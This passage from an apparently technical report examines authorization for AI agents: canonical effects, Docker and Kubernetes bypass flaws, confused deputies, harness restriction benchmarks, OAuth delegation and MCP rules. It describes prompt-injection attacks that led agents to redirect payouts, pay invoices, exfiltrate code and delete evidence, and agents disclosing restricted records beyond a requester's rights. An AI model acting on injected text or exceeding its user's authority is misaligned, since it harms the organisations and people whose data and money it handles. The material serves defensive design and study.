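|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Account logged in to the terminal | Account the token acts for | The employee |
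| Operation | The word "share" and the default access level | Method, endpoint and the stated role | Grant read access |
| Resource | The name "billing", looked up | Repository number 4127 | The billing repository |
| Recipient | The username "dana", looked up | User number 88 | Dana's account |
| Fields affected | Definition of the command | Definition of the endpoint | List of readers |
| Quantity | Number of people named | Number of users in the body | One |
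| Purpose | Record of the assigned task | Record of the assigned task | Review of the billing code |
| Class of data | The repository's label | The repository's label | Confidential source code |
| State | Current permission record | Current permission record | The same version of that record |
| Sink | Registered for the command | Registered for the endpoint | Permission database |

Much of this description is missing from both requests, so the translators have to look up the repository's label and the current permission record. They also have to resolve names in the same way as the software that will carry out the action. If two departments each have a repository called "billing", a translator that picks the wrong one gives the policy a description that is complete but refers to the wrong repository. Zhu and Wang's translators reject ambiguous requests.

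Purpose is probably the hardest field to fill in reliably. Commands and API requests seldom state a purpose, and if the agent supplies one, text that has misled the agent can also determine the purpose it gives. A purpose taken from the record of the assigned task is more trustworthy, but that record shows only what the employee asked for, not why the agent made this particular request.

### What a translation can lose

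The requirements on a translation can be stated with the notation from the definition of consistency, in which E(r, a, s) is the effect of action a by route r in state s. Let T(r, a, s) be the description that the translator produces, and let the policy decide from that description, the party and the state. Two requests with the same effect then get the same decision if

E(r₁, a₁, s) = E(r₂, a₂, s) implies T(r₁, a₁, s) = T(r₂, a₂, s).

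Giving requests with the same effects the same description is enough for consistency but not for security. A translator that gave every request the same description would meet this condition, but the policy could then only allow everything or refuse everything. Security also requires that requests with the same description have the same effects in every respect the policy depends on.

Omitting the recipient from an action's description breaks the security condition. Suppose the owner has agreed to give Dana access, but the command translator omits the recipient. A command that shares the repository with Dana then has the same description as one that shares it with a stranger, so no policy can allow one and refuse the other. The API translator still includes the recipient. A policy that compares recipients when it has them, and otherwise checks only whether the owner has agreed to a new reader,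 would therefore refuse to share the repository with the stranger through the API but allow it through a command.

Zhu and Wang guard against this by requiring every field to hold a value. To test this rule, they deleted each of the ten fields in turn on all 60 routes in their model deployment, and the system rejected all 600 altered versions before they could take effect. It also rejected 120 versions with the wrong kind of action or the wrong handler, command, endpoint, script or tool.

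Those tests cover missing values, but a value can be present and wrong. If a developer enters "none" as the recipient of every sharing command, the description still has all ten fields. The translators also do not fully check the types of the values. Zhu and Wang assume that a description matches what the sink does, and whoever runs the system has to establish this for each kind of effect. They also cite tests of another system, CATP, which could drop a security-relevant difference between requests' arguments before computing the digital fingerprint for its signed records. The signature on such a record would be valid for either request.

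Default values cause a subtler error. The sharing command in the example doesn't specify an access level. Zhu and Wang require translators to fill in defaults before the policy makes its decision, so the translator adds "read". The translator now has its own copy of the hosting service's default. If the service later changes that default to "write", the translator will still describe a read grant and the policy will approve it, but the database will record a write grant. The API request is unaffected because it states the access level explicitly.

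The company can remove this risk by forwarding the completed request with "read" stated in it, so the service doesn't apply a default. This works only if the service accepts an explicit level, and somebody must still update the translator when a new option appears.

A shared description is still a large improvement on a guard at one interface. Zhu and Wang compared several sets of controls on 1,732 test scenarios. A guard on the graphical interface alone gave the right answer in 33.3 percent, and one policy applied to canonical effects did so in 83.1 percent. The 292 scenarios that the policy got wrong involved reusing an approval on another route, a change of state after the decision, or a combination of permitted actions. Zhu and Wang chose the mix of scenarios, which affects these percentages, and they have not released the code or the scenarios. Every request also arrived in a structured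 form that named its fields, so the translators did not have to interpret arbitrary commands, which is difficult.

### The version Docker's plugins judged

A system can also check one version of a request and carry out another. Docker Engine, which runs programs in isolated packages called containers, had such a flaw within a single interface. Its background program, the daemon, carries out users' requests. By default, anyone with access to the daemon can run any Docker command, but an organisation can install an authorization plugin to approve or deny each request.

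In its advisory on CVE-2024-41110, Docker explains that a specially crafted request could make the daemon omit the body, which holds the request's details, when forwarding the request to the authorization plugin. For example, a plugin might let employees start ordinary containers but refuse any with access to the host machine's files, and it would check the body for that access. Without the body, the plugin might approve a request it would otherwise have denied, and the daemon would then carry out the full request.

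The plugin was on the route and the daemon consulted it, so the argument's first premise held. The policy may also have been exactly what the organisation wanted. Only the second premise failed. Docker notes that the danger arose if the plugin did not deny by default, which supports Zhu and Wang's insistence that a request with a missing detail should be rejected.

The flaw was discovered in 2018, and Docker fixed it in version 18.09.1 in January 2019. But, as at Optus, the fix did not reach all the software that needed it, because Docker did not carry it forward to version 19.03 and later versions. Nobody identified the regression until April 2024, and Docker released patches that July. *CVE-2024-41110 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists the enterprise edition of version 19.03 as unaffected, so two editions with the same version number differed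 in whether their authorization plugins could be bypassed.

The 2024 fix was incomplete. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34040*, a crafted request could again make the daemon send the plugin a version without the body. OSV's *CVE-2026-34040* (2026), dated 31 March 2026, lists 29.3.1 as the patched version and rates the 2026 flaw's severity as 8.8 (high). Docker rated the base likelihood of exploitation as low both times. The flaw mattered only to organisations whose plugins inspect the body, but for them the possible damage was serious.

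Repeated repairs of this sort suggest that it is safer to tie the decision to what the system will execute than to block each way the executed action could differ from the approved one. Zhu and Wang's protocol translates the request again just before it takes effect, and proceeds only if the new description matches the approved one. This would catch a body that appeared between the check and the execution, but not a translator that ignored the body both times, since the two descriptions would still match.

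### Whether deleting and emptying are the same

People sometimes disagree about which effects are the same, although the examples so far have assumed that they agree and that software has to recognise those effects. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to delete a file could instead overwrite it with nothing. This destroys the contents, as deletion would, but keeps the file's name.

Zhu and Wang register writing to a document and deleting it as separate families of effects. Under their definition, a system that refuses to delete a document but allows overwriting it is consistent. Whether that is acceptable depends on the policy's purpose. If the company wants to preserve the contents, the two actions do the same harm and should get the same decision. If it wants programs that look for the document to always find one, only deletion does harm.

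A company that cares about the contents could write its rule about the loss of stored information instead of deletion. The translator would then have to report how much of the old content a write replaces. This still leaves gaps, because an agent could replace every figure in a spreadsheet with a zero without changing the file's length. A description of the request alone is never enough to identify harmful overwrites, since the employee might have asked the agent to correct every figure.

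In the PocketOS case, users could undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard but not one made through its API. The ten fields include no separate field for whether an action can be undone, so a designer who did not think to include it would give both deletions the same canonical effect and therefore the same decision. Zhu and Wang's definition of matched actions requires the same security-relevant change at the sink as well as the same description, so under it the two deletions did not match. But the definition helps only a designer who has already recognised that reversibility is relevant to security.

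Whether two requests count as the same action depends on the policy. They are the same if they match on everything the policy is meant to protect, and somebody has to decide what that is before software can compare them.

### One export and ten thousand reads

A company might let a support agent open individual customer records but forbid it to export the customer database. If the agent opens ten thousand records one at a time, it can get the same information as an export would give it.

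The quantity field distinguishes an export of ten thousand records from a read of one, but each of the ten thousand reads has a quantity of one. If the policy considers requests separately, it allows them all. To treat the two approaches alike, it needs a running total. Let qᵢ be the number of records in request i and L the most that the agent may obtain. The policy then allows request n only if

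q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ ≤ L.

A limit of 500 records blocks an export of more than 500 immediately, but blocks individual reads only from the 501st onward. An agent can therefore still get 500 records by reading them one at a time, while the blocked export returns none. Neither method lets it get more than 500.

The company also has to choose what to count and over what period. A daily limit allows an export spread over several weeks, while one that never resets eventually stops a support agent from doing its job. Rereading a record discloses less than reading a new one, so a good count would ignore repeats. The count must include requests from every interface, since separate counters for the screen and the API would double the limit. Zhu and Wang's system keeps a history of completed effects that could support such a count, but the only cumulative rule in their model deployment concerns the disclosure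 of confidential documents to outsiders.

### Programs written on the spot

A shell program can combine commands with conditions and loops, and a coding agent may write a new one for each task. No checker can determine the effects of every such program in advance. Suppose a program runs a calculation and adds a reader to a repository only if the calculation finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such a program adds a reader could also tell whether any calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

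The proof concerns all possible programs, but a checker can still classify many ordinary ones, such as a single command that lists the files in a folder. The more common problem in practice is that a program's effects depend on data the checker doesn't have, such as a file the program will download or a list of names that somebody may edit before it runs.

Zhu and Wang exclude free-form shell programs from their guarantees. They advise companies to either expose a limited set of operations with defined arguments or treat shell access as outside the protected system. This considerably restricts coding agents, which are useful in large part because they can run any program.

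A company can avoid some of the need to predict what a program will do by checking each effect when it reaches a sink, such as a permission database. If a program loops through a list and adds fifty people to a repository, the database receives fifty requests, each naming one person, and can check them without anyone having to analyse the loop. It can refuse the thirtieth request because the owner never agreed to add that person, but the first twenty-nine people will already have access. The program may also handle a refusal partway through badly, and somebody will have to decide whether to reverse the earlier changes.

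### Restrictions in six coding harnesses

Most coding agents in use today rely on simpler controls than canonical effects. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well some of these controls work. It surveyed 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, such as lists of allowed commands and limits on network access, and confirmed 205 implementations, 109 of which were off by default.

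The researchers then tested nine of the mechanisms in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six harnesses ran the same language model, GLM-5.2, on 23 programming and analysis tasks, totalling 2,500 trials and 81,155 tool calls. Each user's instruction was legitimate, but the researchers planted misleading material in places such as documentation, tool descriptions and database records. This material usually presented an unauthorized action as a routine step. Wherever a harness let them switch a mechanism on and off, they ran the same task and attack ten times with it on and ten times with it off, keeping the other settings fixed.

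The benchmark used automated checks to measure effects directly, such as whether a protected file had changed or an attacker's server had received secret data. This avoids crediting an agent that refuses an action in words but performs it anyway. The attack rates below are the shares of these checks that found an unauthorized effect, and the task rates are the shares of checks on the legitimate work that passed. One trial could include several checks of each kind.

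| Restriction | Harnesses compared | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task checks passed, off | Task checks passed, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 6 | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 4 | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| MCP permissions | 6 | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Path restriction | 4 | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
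| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |

An allowlist names the commands an agent may run. With one in place, half of the attack checks still found an unauthorized effect. An agent could still carry out a refused operation through a program that the list permitted. The protection also varied by task. Across the six harnesses, attack success fell from 98.3 to 28.3 percent in a task about formatting tables, but only from 97.8 to 71.7 percent in one about reading command-line arguments. It also varied by product, from 18.3 percent in Qwen Code to 95 percent in gptme. This may be partly because "allowlist" covers different controls, since some harnesses deny a command that is not on the list and others ask for approval.

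The MCP results show more clearly what happens when one tool name covers several effects. In two of the three tasks, the attack tried to get the agent to use a privileged tool it did not need. Permissions that removed such tools cut attack success from 78.3 to 16.7 percent in one task and from 88.3 percent to zero in the other. In the third task, an unmodified database tool returned false business records that encouraged the agent to delete evidence, raise privileges and change policies. Attack success fell only from 81.7 to 77.1 percent because, Zhu and colleagues explain, some operations the agent retained could still alter protected state. Preventing this would require a rule that distinguishes between the things a permitted tool can do.

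Network isolation nearly eliminated the attacks it was tested on. It restricts an effect, communication with other machines, so nobody has to list the commands that might produce it. However, agents passed 162 fewer checks on their legitimate work, 161 of which required the network. They passed 437 of 480 checks on local code before isolation and 436 after.

One of the network tasks shows how isolation made legitimate work fail. The agent had to download a software package from a registry, but installing it also triggered a hidden transmission to an attacker. Isolation blocked the download, which prevented the transmission but also kept the installation from finishing. A rule that distinguished between recipients could in principle have allowed traffic to the registry and blocked traffic to the attacker. Read-only mode had a similar problem. It prevented most lasting changes, and 347 of the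 367 additional failures on legitimate work were in checks that required such changes. Like a name rule, an effect rule can be too coarse if it leaves out the details that distinguish useful work from harm.

Path restrictions, which limit where an agent can read or write files, gave the most divided results. With them in place, attack success averaged 46.9 percent across the four agents, but no agent was close to that average. Attack success fell from 100 percent to zero in Codex CLI and from 90 percent to zero in gptme. It stayed at 97.5 percent in Claude Code and fell only from 92.5 to 90 percent in Qwen Code.

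The setting in Codex CLI was its sandbox mode, which confined writing to the project's workspace. Zhu and colleagues do not specify the setting they used in Claude Code, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The settings may have acted at different layers. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) distinguishes tool restrictions in an agent's own settings from an operating-system sandbox, which also restricts every program the agent starts. If Claude Code's setting governed only the agent's own file tools, a helper program could still have written outside the permitted folders. The attacks did rely on helper steps that wrote or deleted files there, which fits this explanation, but the benchmark did not test it. The result also does not show that Claude Code would do as badly with a sandbox.

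### Where names are good enough

The denylist result is the best evidence for name rules. Lists of forbidden commands cut attack success from 41.7 to 1.3 percent, and agents also did slightly better at their legitimate work. In several trials without a list, the attack made the agent copy a secret signing key into a report, which spoiled the report, so blocking the copying protected both the key and the report.

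All of that improvement came from one of the two denylist tasks. In the other, no agent produced the unauthorized effect even without a list. In the task where the attack worked, its success rate fell from 83.3 to 2.5 percent across the four harnesses. This is evidence that agents don't always find a way around a refusal. The misleading material presented the forbidden step as necessary, but when the list blocked that step, the agents hardly ever achieved the same result by another route.

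The comparison with allowlists is less informative than it looks, because the two restrictions were tested on different tasks and against different attacks. The tests also used the same attacks with the list on and off, but an attacker who knew the list could ask for the same effect under another name. Attacks still succeeded 10 percent of the time in Codex CLI and 40 percent in gptme, two products with built-in denylists that the researchers could not switch off for comparison. GLM-5.2 was also the only model tested, and a more capable or persistent one might search harder for another route.

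Another approach is to have a reviewer consider each request instead of matching it against a list. Having a separate language model review the harnesses' permission requests, instead of approving them all automatically, reduced attack success from 95.6 percent to 29.2 percent. It also reduced the share of checks on legitimate work that agents passed, from 95.4 percent to 77.1 percent. Attack success under review ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7 percent in Codex CLI. All the harnesses had the same reviewer and criteria, so much of this spread probably came from which requests each harness submitted for review.

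A denylist is therefore worth having for a harmful command with a well-known name, since it takes little effort and sometimes stops nearly every attempt to run the command. But it is a poor way to guarantee that nobody can cause a particular effect. That guarantee requires a small set of operations with defined arguments, translators that include every detail the policy depends on, and a check on the version of the request that the system will execute. Granting access to a repository can meet these conditions. Because an unrestricted terminal cannot meet them, the company has to judge a program's effects where they reach the permission database instead of trying to predict them from the program's text.

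## Whose authority a request carries

An authorization check can recognise an action correctly and still apply the wrong person's permissions. In the repository example, this happens when an agent running under an administrator's account shares the repository on behalf of an employee who isn't allowed to share it. The argument's third premise rules this out by requiring each request to carry the authority of the right party.

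### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known failure of this kind happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the story with some details changed. Customers could run a compiler that Tymshare kept in a directory called SYSX and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also counted which language features people used and wrote the counts to a statistics file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

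SYSX also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system opened the file and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and the request to open the file did not specify whose authority should apply. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It wrote debugging output for the customer and statistics for Tymshare, and it had no way to separate the permissions it had from each.

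*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a short formal definition. Let P(x) be the set of actions that party x may perform. A confused deputy occurs when user u sends a request to deputy d, and d performs action a as a result, although

a ∉ P(u) and a ∈ P(d).

This definition is too broad if the actions are low-level operations. When someone resets a forgotten password, a program writes to a password database that the person cannot write to directly, but nobody would call that program confused. The problem disappears if P(u) lists effects instead, because the person may change only their own password and the program does only that. The third premise therefore relies on the second, since a check that uses a bad description of the action will also compare the action with the wrong permission.

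Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write debugging output in SYSX, but some people had good reasons to put it there. He also considered having it refuse the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare instead added a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using, so a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. This worked for the compiler, but other programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files.

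Hardy concluded that systems should use capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not choose it as the output file.

### An assistant that can read more than its user

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example in which an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee isn't allowed to read the human resources database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. The employee's login is genuine and the agent's account has the necessary permission, so the database returns the salaries.

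In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents disclose restricted information in this way. In their simulated company, an agent passed a requester's question to a specialist agent that could read restricted records, and an inventory listed what the requester was allowed to receive. They ran the workflow 90 times in total across ten language models. Restricted information reached the requester in 70 runs, or 77.8 percent. The rate for individual models ranged from 11.1 percent to 100 percent, with four of the ten at 100 percent.

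The specialist had a channel for asking what the requester could see, but it did not ask in any of the 90 runs. The agent that relayed its answers was little help as a second check, since it passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

In 30 runs involving personnel records, salaries never reached the requester, but performance ratings did in 21, and so did information about who was on a performance plan or watch list. The models may have been protecting whatever sounded confidential instead of checking what the requester was allowed to see. An employee who sees an assistant refuse to discuss pay would probably assume that it checks permissions, but the refusal doesn't show that.

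Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow to pass the requester's authenticated permissions along with the question. None of 20 new runs disclosed restricted information, and all 20 still produced a response to the task. The new runs used only one model, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Still, the result is encouraging because the repair supplied information the system had lacked, without relying on the model to request it.

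### Three ways to give an agent permissions

Developers can give an agent its own permissions, the user's permissions, or only those that both have. Suppose an employee and a company's assistant have these permissions:

P(employee) = {read code, edit code, read calendar}

P(agent) = {read code, read calendar, read salaries}

Their overlap is

P(employee) ∩ P(agent) = {read code, read calendar}.

The employee makes three requests, and the decision on each depends on the design.

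| Request | Agent's own account | User's full rights | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the billing code | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| List everyone's salaries | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Correct an error in the billing code | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

An agent with its own account is the easiest to build, because one credential serves everybody. It is also safe if everyone who can use the agent is allowed to do everything it can do, as with an assistant that answers questions about a public timetable. In the example, however, the agent wrongly reveals the salaries, and it also wrongly refuses an edit that the employee could make directly in the code editor.

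A shared account also makes mistakes hard to trace, since the service's records name only the agent. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

Letting the agent borrow the user's full rights solves the salary problem and matches what the employee could do without an agent. But it gives the agent far more access than most tasks require. For example, an agent that only has to summarise the code can also edit it. According to *AC4A* (2026), letting an agent create one calendar event typically requires granting it access to the whole calendar API, which may also let it read and change existing events. The paper proposes finer permissions that apply to both API calls and web pages, so that the agent does not gain rights by switching to the browser.

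The overlap protects the salaries and also lets the company limit what the agent can do. If the company doesn't trust the agent to edit code, the agent won't edit code for anyone, however senior. The drawback is that the agent refuses legitimate work. When enough people complain, an administrator may give the agent's account more permissions, until the overlap is nearly the same as each user's full rights.

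A strict overlap would also have broken Hardy's compiler. Customers had no right to write to the statistics file, so the compiler could not have written to it while running for a customer. Many agents have similar tasks, such as recording their actions in a log that users must not be able to alter. The sensible arrangement is to apply the overlap to whatever the user asks for and have ordinary code perform the agent's own tasks under a separate account, so that the language model cannot choose which authority to use.

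Even the overlap may be too wide for a particular task. If the employee asks only for a summary of the code, the agent doesn't need the calendar. Let T be the set of actions the task requires, here {read code}. The agent should then receive

P(employee) ∩ P(agent) ∩ T = {read code}.

Calculating the first two sets mostly means looking up permissions. The third is harder because a person or a system has to work out what a request in ordinary language requires.

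### Several people, one agent

Suppose a personnel manager, who may read salaries, asks the same agent about them in a group chat that includes the employee. The manager and the agent both have permission, so the overlap of their permissions allows the request. The agent posts the answer in the chat, where the employee reads it.

For a disclosure, the check has to consider everybody who will see the result. If the readers are u₁ to uₙ, the agent may disclose the salaries only if

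read salaries ∈ P(agent) ∩ P(u₁) ∩ … ∩ P(uₙ).

*Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) argues for this rule and for applying it to the channel where the answer appears. Kolhe works on agent security at Okta, which sells identity software, but the reasoning doesn't depend on any product. The rule becomes restrictive in large groups. In a channel with 300 members, the overlap may contain little beyond what every new recruit can read, and a private reply to the manager would be more useful.

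The rule should apply differently to changes. If the manager asks the agent to correct a job title, it doesn't matter that someone else in the chat couldn't have corrected it. The requester needs permission to make the change, while the readers need permission only to see whatever the agent reveals in making it.

When people share an agent, it may hold a token for each of them, and it could use a manager's token to answer an employee's question about salaries. In the systems that *Proof-of-Continuity* criticises, whoever holds a token may use all the privileges attached to it. The manager's token shows that the agent may read salaries, but not that the request came from the manager.

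Memory can cause the same disclosure without any token. If the agent reads the salaries for the manager in the morning and remembers them, it can answer the employee's question in the afternoon without querying the database, so the database's access check never runs. The system in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) therefore keeps a separate context, memory and set of tool results for each user. This works if the separation is complete, but it also stops the agent from passing harmless knowledge between colleagues, which is one reason to share an agent.

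An easier alternative is to tell the model who may see what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a test that gives the model a list of authorized users and tells it to refuse everyone else. The test scores both leaks and failures to help the people on the list, which is a good way to measure the trade-off. But the model still makes the decision, and the 90 runs in the simulated company give little reason to rely on it to protect salary data.

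### The wrong identity at the back end

A flaw in Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, shows how an intermediary can accidentally let users act under its identity. Users send requests to a central API server, which can open connections to other servers behind it. According to NVD's *CVE-2018-1002105* (2018), the API server mishandled certain error responses, so a user could connect through it to a back-end server and then send arbitrary requests over that connection under the API server's own credentials.

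Tenable's *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Publicly Disclosed (CVE-2018-1002105)* explains that the requester needed permission to establish a connection. That permission did not cover the later requests, which went directly to the back end and appeared to come from the most trusted component in the system. The Kubernetes team disclosed the flaw on 3 December 2018 and released three corrected versions. OSV's *CVE-2018-1002105* (2018) lists its severity as 9.8 out of 10.

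The back end could not have applied the overlap in any check, because it received no information that a user was involved. Using a service account for an agent has the same effect, even when no software is faulty.

The opposite error is to pass on a user's identity without good evidence that the user made the request. ServiceNow's Virtual Agent chatbot had this problem. Companies use ServiceNow's platform to handle internal requests such as equipment orders. People can write to the chatbot from outside programs such as Slack, so ServiceNow has to link each outside writer to a ServiceNow account.

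AppOmni, the security company that found the flaw, describes two mistakes in the connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The connections used the same secret for every customer, and they treated anyone who supplied that secret and a user's email address as that user. An outsider could therefore write to the chatbot as an administrator without a password or a second proof of identity.

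ServiceNow had another API through which outside agents could reach the same underlying system, and it required a ServiceNow account. Both routes led to the same AI agents but required very different evidence of the requester's identity. A company that compared only the two routes' permission rules would have found nothing wrong, because both applied the permissions of the named user.

Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, used the weaker route to have an AI agent create a new account and make it an administrator. The agent's tool prompted for confirmation before each change, but Costello was impersonating the user and could confirm the changes himself. Asking a user to approve an action is useful only if the system has verified that the user is the one answering.

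The agent made the flaw much worse. AppOmni judged that impersonation alone carried relatively little risk, because an attacker could at most send misleading messages to support staff. Limiting the agent to permissions it shared with the user would not have prevented the damage either, because the check would have used the permissions of a real administrator, who was allowed to create accounts but had not asked for one.

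ServiceNow repaired most of the installations it hosts on 30 October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report. It replaced the credentials and removed the powerful example agent that Costello used. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni warns that customers may have built equally powerful agents or equally weak connections, and recommends a second proof of identity whenever a system links someone writing from outside to an account. AppOmni sells products for this problem, but its recommendation addresses the step that failed.

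### What a delegated token can carry

Delegated tokens are the usual way to give a program some of a user's authority without giving it the user's password. Under OAuth, the standard most web services use for this, the user approves a request and an authorization server issues the token. The token has an audience, which is the service that should accept it, and a scope, which lists broad permissions such as reading files. It usually expires after a short time.

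In the example, the employee might approve a token whose audience is an MCP server for code and whose scope is limited to reading. If somebody steals the token, the salary database should reject it because that database is not its audience, and the code server should reject any attempt to edit with it because editing is outside its scope.

Often the MCP server has to call another service, such as the one that hosts the repository. The token exchange standard (RFC 8693) covers this step. The server presents the token it received and obtains a new one for the next service. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, explain that the new token records the chain of delegation. The hosting service then has the information it needs to calculate the overlap, because the token shows that the request comes from the assistant on behalf of the employee. They rate the standard as only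 partly ensuring that each new token is narrower than the last. A careless deployment could exchange a token that allows reading one repository for one that covers all of them.

MCP had no authorization framework when it launched in November 2024. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes since then and warns that servers from the first year may still rely on assumptions the specification has dropped. The current rules, set out in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), date from 28 July 2026. A client must name the server it wants a token for and send the token with every web request. The server must confirm that the token is valid and was issued for that server.

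If an MCP server calls another API, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token for that API, and the server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". Otherwise the API would have to accept tokens issued for the MCP server, which would defeat the purpose of restricting each token to a specific audience.

The same document addresses one kind of confused deputy. Some MCP servers connect many clients to an outside service under a single fixed identity. Such a server must obtain the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding that client's request for access. Otherwise, the service may recognize the same identity each time, and the user's consent for one client could give another client access.

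Authorization is optional in MCP, and its authorization rules cover only connections over the web. When a server runs as a local program on the user's machine, it should take credentials from its environment. The same tool could therefore act with a narrow token when it runs remotely and with the employee's stored login when it runs locally. A company that wants the same authorization decisions in both cases has to arrange that itself.

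The ban on forwarding tokens does not ensure that the user's identity reaches the next service either, because the separate token it requires need not represent the user. A server could comply by calling the hosting service under its own account, as in the first of the three designs. The server would then have to check the request against the employee's permissions itself, since the hosting service could not.

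The specification also lets a server decide which scopes an operation requires. If a client lacks one, the server should tell it which scope is missing, and a client acting for a user should normally try to obtain a new token. The client requests the missing scope along with those it requested before, so that it keeps the earlier ones. This is convenient for a long task, but the agent's authority tends to grow as it works. If misleading text leads the agent to attempt something new, the user may see a request for one more permission when refusing it would interrupt the work.

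Dantuluri and Sundi point out that when one agent delegates to another, MCP neither requires authority to narrow at each step nor records the chain from agent to agent. They built a broker that does both and compared it with a system that passes one broad token to every agent. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent with the broad token could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment, while one under the broker could perform 1.5 on average. This difference follows almost directly from the design, since the broker's tokens list only the actions in the assigned task, but it does show how much unneeded authority a broad token grants. Their company sells a product based on the same principles.

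They also report that the broker fails to stop an attacker who steals a token and can also present the identity of the agent that owns it. Delegated tokens can carry identity from one service to the next, but they cannot correct a mistake like ServiceNow's, where the system identified the wrong person at the start.

### Instructions from people with no authority

Prompt injection lets someone use authority they do not have, even when every credential is valid. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it makes the payment.

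The sender of that message corresponds to Tymshare's customer, and the agent to the compiler. P(sender), the set of things the sender may do in the company's systems, is empty. The sender had permission to deliver an email, and the agent had permission to read it, but neither permission allowed the sender to give the agent instructions. The language model receives the user's request and the email as text in the same context, and might act on either.

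Surapani and colleagues conclude from this that the possible harm depends much more on what the agent can do when it reads the text than on how clever the text is. An agent that can only read invoices cannot pay one, however persuasive the message is. Filters that look for malicious text are still worthwhile, but a filter that misses a few percent of messages is weak protection for payments, because the attacker can send another.

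Models often attempt an unauthorized action when injected text presents it as a necessary part of the user's task. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests of this attack on 27 models. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3 percent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9 percent. The tests ran in a sandbox and counted attempts, so they do not show how often an attack would cause damage in a deployed system.

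Mellafe Zuvic also examined three agent-building toolkits: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let developers limit which tools the model could call, but by default none checked whether the values in a call, such as the destination of a refund, were authorized. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's default handling carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account.

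An external check denied the same call because the account was not on a list the merchant had approved. Injected text could not change this list, even though it could change the account the model asked for. Another model attacked the check over 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal, but none of its 29 unauthorized attempts succeeded. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of such a policy may come from a model's output, even indirectly, because text that corrupts the request could then also corrupt the rule.

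A list works well for payouts because a merchant knows the right accounts in advance, but many tasks are less predictable. An agent that answers customers has to write to people it has never dealt with, and it learns where to write from text those people supply. For such cases, Surapani and colleagues propose labeling everything the model reads with its source. The check can then verify that the material behind a request came from somebody entitled to make it. They also suggest that an agent that has read untrusted material should lose its permission to make changes until somebody authorizes them again.

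This second rule would have stopped the invoice payment. It would also interrupt much ordinary work, because most of what an office agent reads comes from other people. It seems reasonable for payments and permission changes but excessive for saving a draft.

### Whether identity can reveal intent

Verifying who made a request does not show what they intended. Suppose the employee and the agent are both allowed to read the billing code and send email outside the company. The employee asks for a summary of the code, but a comment in the code instructs the agent to email the whole file to a stranger, and it complies. The employee's identity is correct, the token is genuine, and both the employee and the agent have permission for both actions. Dantuluri and Sundi describe the agent's version of the confused deputy in similar terms, as an authorized agent put to an unintended use. Their broker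 can block such a use only if it falls outside what the token permits.

The third premise is insufficient, as the objection shows, but the argument never relied on it alone. The agent could also have emailed the salaries without the right identity. Using the right identity limits the permissions the agent can misuse to those it shares with the employee, and at least lets an investigator find out whose task led to the message.

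The check can also account for some of what the user intended. *DelegateGuard* (2026) converts the user's authorization into an initial grant that specifies a purpose, the kinds of data involved, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many times agents may delegate it. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but not a wider one. A monitor outside the model checks every operation that moves data. If the grant for the summary includes no outside recipients, the monitor blocks the email even though the employee could have sent it.

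Authorization then depends entirely on the initial grant, the task set T from the earlier example, which DelegateGuard relies on a trusted component to produce. Like the purpose field in a canonical effect, the grant must not come from an agent that has already read misleading text. Producing it from the user's words alone avoids this, but requests are often vague, and Surapani and colleagues note that a manipulated request may lead to a broader grant than the user meant.

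Some requests don't specify what the employee is authorizing. If the employee says "send the summary to whoever needs it", they haven't decided who should receive it, so no check can determine which recipients they authorized. The agent can propose recipients, and the employee can approve them by name before the message is sent. This takes a few seconds for two colleagues, but if the agent asks forty times a day, the employee will probably start approving without reading.

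## Restrictions that hide or discourage an action without forbidding it

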